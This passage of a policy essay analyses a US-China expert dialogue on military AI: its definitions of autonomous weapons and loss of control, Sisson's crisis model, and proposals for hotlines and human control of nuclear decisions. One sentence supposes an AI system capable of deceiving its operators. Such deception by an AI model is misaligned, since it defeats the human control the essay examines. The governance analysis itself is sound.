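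The difference over autonomous weapons matters most to a negotiator. The Chinese experts took China's position from a paper their government submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which proposed that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. The wording suggests that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. Such a ban would therefore cover very little, since a manufacturer could escape it by adding a way to call off the attack. An American who heard a Chinese diplomat support a ban on "autonomous weapons" might think the offer was much broader than it was.

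Some weapons fit neither China's "acceptable" class nor its "unacceptable" one. For example, a radar-hunting drone that its operators cannot recall is not "unacceptable", because it attacks only radars and does not learn, but nobody can intervene, so it is not "acceptable" either. A negotiator would need to ask what rules China wants for such weapons.

The Chinese definition of meaningful human control is stricter than the American one in one respect, because it requires a human in the loop to confirm the target and approve the strike. The American definition concerns how well people understand the weapon and the situation, so a well-informed officer might satisfy it by launching the radar-hunting drone and leaving it to find a target. But the Chinese authors say the phrase is "not an official military term" and comes from scholars, and the Pentagon does not use it as its standard either.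 A promise of meaningful human control would commit neither military to much unless the negotiators specified who must approve what, and when.

The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader because the word "or" lets it cover a system that fails to do what people intended, even if they can still control it. If a logistics program sends fuel to the wrong base and a clerk switches it off, the Chinese definition covers the error, but the American one does not because the clerk was still in charge. The Chinese text also applies the phrase to extremists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. If the two governments promised to report every "loss of control" to each other, they would have different ideas of what to report.

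Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, also suggests applying two legal tests from cases about states and armed groups to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The owner of an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets might not have effective control of a particular strike even when the weapon worked as planned, and a government could try to use that to avoid responsibility.

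The American experts also define catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For existential risk, they apply the same percentages to the whole world. The population threshold is very high for large countries, at roughly 70 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, so an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people in either country would not count as catastrophic by that measure. The threshold for existential risk is lower than the term usually implies, since it normally means human extinction or something close to it.

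### Disagreement about general AI

Hass noticed that the Chinese members were more skeptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across many kinds of tasks. They doubted that it would come soon, and some doubted that it would come at all.

Dong suggested that Chinese thought treats intelligence as something that grows through experience and is never complete, while Western philosophy is more comfortable with absolute knowledge, and so with AGI as an achievable goal. Dong also gave a practical explanation that is easier to test: Chinese start-ups have less patient investors, so they must build products that make money quickly. Lu thought the current approach of using more data and larger models would not lead to AGI because such models were good at generating text and images but little else, which is now a badly outdated description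 of their abilities.

The disagreement did not divide neatly by country. Dong said many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years but doubted that large language models were the only way to get there. Xiao described a "very fierce debate" within China. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (September 2026), she wrote that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Zhipu had recently spoken in public about AGI and the need to evaluate its safety, and that China and the United States were beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. Lu, however, saw a difference in strategy, writing in CISS's June 2026 collection that American policy concentrates on making the most capable models, while China tries to spread AI through its economy and does not use the term AGI in its strategic documents.

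Schneider replied at the webinar that AGI is a matter of degree, and that whether a system qualifies is a somewhat academic question. Leaders' beliefs matter more, because they determine whether leaders will let AI make large strategic decisions, including decisions about war. This is a good argument about delegation, since a president who overestimates a mediocre system could give it too much authority, whatever experts call it. The argument is less helpful for the loss of control that the teams discussed in later rounds, because a system capable of deceiving its operators would be dangerous even if no leader believed in AGI.

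### Has China published its rules for military AI?

A journalist in the webinar's audience asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Schneider said the dialogue had been asymmetric throughout, because the United States had published policies and discussed them openly while the Americans were "still waiting" for public statements from the Chinese side.

Taken literally, this was already wrong in January 2025. China had submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a UN conference on December 13, 2021 (Zhu, 2021, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*). The Chinese glossary published five months before the webinar quotes the 2022 paper on autonomous weapons. Chinese officers have since repeated the position in public. In May 2026, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, the leader of the Chinese military's delegation of scholars, Meng Xiangqing, said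 that people must make the final decision to use weapons. He also said China would support a legally binding agreement when conditions were right (Guo and Su, 2026, *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展*).

Schneider was probably right about a narrower point, and probably still is. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before deployment. China's position papers and speeches set out the rules it favors for other governments, but not what tests a Chinese weapon must pass or who has to approve it. Qi Haotian of Peking University, comparing the two countries in CISS's 2026 collection, nevertheless calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory". Qi's evidence includes China's calls for prudence and its support for rules at the United Nations, which are proposals for all countries and don't show what the Chinese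 armed forces require of themselves.

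## What has the dialogue proposed, and has it influenced governments?

The dialogue's members have mostly proposed ways to keep an accident from turning into a war. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings and a member of the American team, has given the fullest account of how such a war might start. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* contains her model of what she calls an AI-powered military crisis, along with responses from three other members. The paper dates from between July 2025 and April 2026, since one response cites the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and Brookings had the paper online by the following April.

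### An accident in four phases

Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis begins when an AI-enabled military system fails, or when a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. She lists three kinds of technical failure: an AI model error that people can identify, one that they cannot, and a natural disturbance that distorts a signal. She also lists four kinds of government use. A government may disrupt another country's system, for example by flooding a radar with false data, or destroy it, for example by bombing the radar, and each may be either deliberate or accidental (or unauthorized).

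Suppose a solar storm distorts the satellite signal that guides an American surveillance drone near the Chinese coast (the initiation). The drone flies off course and crashes into a fishing boat (the action), killing eight people (the effect). China responds by ordering its ships to shoot down other American drones in the area. If the software on one ship then mistakes a crewed patrol plane for a drone, China's response starts a second, more serious crisis.

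The Chinese commander in this story never sees the solar storm. Sisson points out that other states observe only what a system does, so a malfunction and an attack can look the same. She distinguishes governance, which aims to make crises less likely, from preparedness, which aims to limit the harm once a crisis begins. Testing the drone against signal loss would be governance, and a joint plan for rescuing the boat's crew would be preparedness.

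The two governments cannot deal with every danger at once, so Sisson offers three ways of ranking them. The usual one is risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its harm. This fails when nobody knows the probabilities. For example, a drone accident that would kill 100 people and had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year would cause an average of one death a year. A false warning of a nuclear attack might kill a million people. That would average a tenth of a death a year if its yearly chance were 1 in 10 million, but 1,000 deaths if it were 1 in 1,000, so the false warning could rank below the drone accident or far above it. There is too little experience of military AI failures to show which probability is closer, so each government could choose the one that puts its preferred subject first.

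The second method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could start a crisis. Sisson concedes that people will not foresee them all. The count also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided, since a drone incident that could happen in ten places can be counted as one scenario or ten. The third method is to start with the systems closest to military use. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, thought this the most practical method but warned that it could miss an immature technology that suddenly enters service. Sun would therefore start with mature systems while monitoring the rest. Sisson saw no basis for trusting one method more than another, so her model gives negotiators a common way to argue about priorities but does not determine what those priorities should be.

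### Three replies

In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl considered what would happen after the two sides agreed on priorities. States find it hard to control a technology when they cannot tell its military uses from its civilian ones. AI has this problem because the same cyber software may run on both military and civilian networks, and because a drone that uses AI looks like one that does not. An inspector can count missiles, but would have to examine a drone's code to learn what it does. Kahl expected this much openness to expose weaknesses or help spies, which could discourage both countries from agreeing to it.

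He therefore looked for "no-regrets" measures worth taking even without verification. The two militaries could agree on categories of AI failure, exchange documents, but not code, about how they test AI systems, and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. They could also promise not to use AI to fake messages on crisis channels, and agree on a way to check that a voice or text is genuine. Two of his proposals would restrict military action directly. A person would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one side's jets intercept the other's, and neither side would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

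Kahl cited Cold War arms control treaties as evidence that rivals can cooperate. His point about verification weakens the comparison, because Washington and Moscow could check many of those limits with satellites and inspectors. The pledge on encounters would also be hard to verify, because a pilot cannot see whether a person or a program fired the other aircraft's weapons. It might still be worth having if it changed how each side trained its crews and programmed its aircraft.

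Sun doubted that having a human in or on the loop proves much, because in many systems that officially have one, the person gives only formal approval or symbolic oversight. For example, an officer who must approve a new target every ten seconds, on a screen that shows only the software's conclusion, has little chance to refuse. Sun wanted governments to be able to demonstrate that human control is genuine. They would keep that control over nuclear command and target identification, but could gradually let some reconnaissance and logistics systems run without it. Demonstrating control raises the same problem Kahl described, because the evidence is inside systems that neither military wants to open to inspection.

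Xiao Qian thought the main obstacle was the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, others feel less safe and arm in turn, which can leave everyone less secure. Xiao saw this in American export controls, which Washington defends as security measures and Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. She proposed that each side define the areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and work together on the rest. Her account is somewhat one-sided, since most of her examples of harmful competition are American and she presents China's military rise mainly as something that alarmed Washington.

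Sisson accepted that her model leaves out technical detail and politics. She said most discussion of military AI is either too technical for policymakers to use or too abstract to be productive, and that she had deliberately simplified the model so that experts from both countries could argue about the same concepts. She intended it "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful when politics allowed. That is a reasonable defense, but it means the only real test of the model is whether officials ever use it.

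### The proposals of 2026

In CISS's June 2026 collection, Qi Haotian argued that the higher the level at which armed forces use AI, the greater the danger. A smarter drone mostly affects a single fight, although the fight could spread. Software that combines intelligence and directs strikes across a region could turn a local incident into a larger confrontation before commanders regain control. At the strategic level, AI might help one side find a weaker rival's hidden nuclear weapons. The rival could then fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. Qi also pointed out that AI enters strategic decisions at many points besides the decision to launch. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still rely on a false warning from software.

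Qi's most practical idea was a communication channel with a deliberately narrow purpose. Officials would use it to establish whether a strange AI event was real or faked and whether it was spreading, not to assign blame or resolve the whole crisis. A short template would cover the time, the sector affected, how confident officials were about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the problem. In the story of the drone and the fishing boat, Washington could quickly report when the drone lost its signal and that it had grounded the other drones.

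Sun was more cautious in the same collection. He proposed that the two governments build on what they had already agreed about nuclear weapons before attempting detailed military talks. They could, for example, ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington, the dialogue published two essays, one by Sisson and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Her rule is weaker than Kahl's pledge, which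 would rule out using AI against nuclear command systems at all, because it would allow an attack that a person had ordered. Armed forces that plan such attacks would probably find her version easier to accept, and it still addresses the risk that an AI system acts on its own and the other side thinks a person ordered it.

Jiang wanted explicit red lines under which AI could not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would have special protection. He also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, a term the two teams' glossaries define differently, and proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. For example, one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

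Some evidence suggests that a hotline would not work. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has noted that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have chosen a response, which AsiaOne quoted her as saying "may take days if not longer". That would be too slow for the exchanges Jiang was worried about, which last minutes. Qi's template would help a little because it gives leaders less to decide, but somebody in Beijing would still need permission to send it before the leaders had met. The governments would have to grant that permission in advance, which is probably harder than installing the line.

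### What the governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass called that meeting "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast in July 2026, saying that the two sides had not prepared properly and arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the result. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI dialogue did not meet again for more than two years after Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology.

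Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The delegations were there for trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

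After the Washington summit later that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'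 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that finds and attacks a radar by itself would be covered by the first version but might not be by the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

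### Did the dialogue cause any of this?

Kahl has linked the dialogue to the Lima statement, and the order of events is consistent with that. Shortly before the Geneva talks, he and Hass reported in a Brookings article that the two teams already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials in both capitals could have learned of this agreement from the teams' summary reports months before the leaders endorsed the principle.

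But both governments had already stated the principle separately. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review called for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Washington then promoted similar language abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. China's representative endorsed the principle at the UN Security Council in July 2023. In Lima, the two presidents went further by affirming it together. The dialogue may have made that easier by showing Chinese officials that the subject was safe to discuss with Americans, or the leaders may simply have been joining a wider agreement. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites Lima as evidence of a "growing international consensus".

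Kahl's account also has limits as evidence, because he led the dialogue's American team and was probably not among the negotiators. By November 2024 he had been at Brookings for more than a year. Testimony from the officials who drafted the text would be stronger evidence. Kahl, Sun, Xiao and Qi all cite Lima with approval in their later papers, but none of them credits the dialogue with it in those papers. Qi says that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

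The members' essays on an incident channel preceded Bessent's proposal but probably appeared too late to have prompted it. Xiao proposed emergency contact points on September 3, Jiang's essay on a hotline followed about a week later, and Bessent made his proposal on September 20. The two governments had known since May that they would discuss AI, and the members were probably writing with the summit in mind. The idea is also old. Dong Ting recalled in CISS's collection that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis took close to twelve hours to receive and decode, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the next year.

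The official channel also differs from Jiang's proposal, which called for a communication line between the two countries' armed forces. Xiao wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda for the talks, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Any influence of the Chinese team's ideas on its government was not yet visible. The dialogue's earlier private reports may have had some effect, but AsiaOne reported in September that neither government had publicly endorsed the dialogue's proposals.

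### Is Track II worth the effort?

Skeptics of Track II object that its members cannot commit their governments to anything, and the Geneva meeting supports their view. Hass and Kahl had written in their Brookings article that the teams worked discreetly, in part to help prepare the way for official talks. Yet after nine rounds of the dialogue, the two governments came to Geneva without a shared idea of the agenda.

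Some participants' remarks also support the skeptics. Xiao wrote that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. Qi said the next step is to "break through bureaucratic barriers" so the experts' ideas reach military decision-makers. If they are right, another round of expert talks would mostly advance the work that is already furthest along.

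David Edelman values Track II because outsiders have time for it and governments can disown the results. On Brookings' podcast, he compared it to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments could also accept or ignore. The comparison is a little too favorable to Track II, because governments nominate the members of such UN groups. Edelman also argued that the United States and China, even without trust, share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that Washington and Moscow managed to talk during the Cold War.

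The deniability that Edelman values also makes his case hard to test, since a government that borrows an idea from a private dialogue has good reason not to say so. He said only that he hoped the dialogue had given officials better ideas than they would otherwise have had, not that it had changed policy. Qi's template, which covers what a government should report in the first minutes of an AI incident, may be one such idea. The two governments will need to agree on what to report before their new channel can be of much use.
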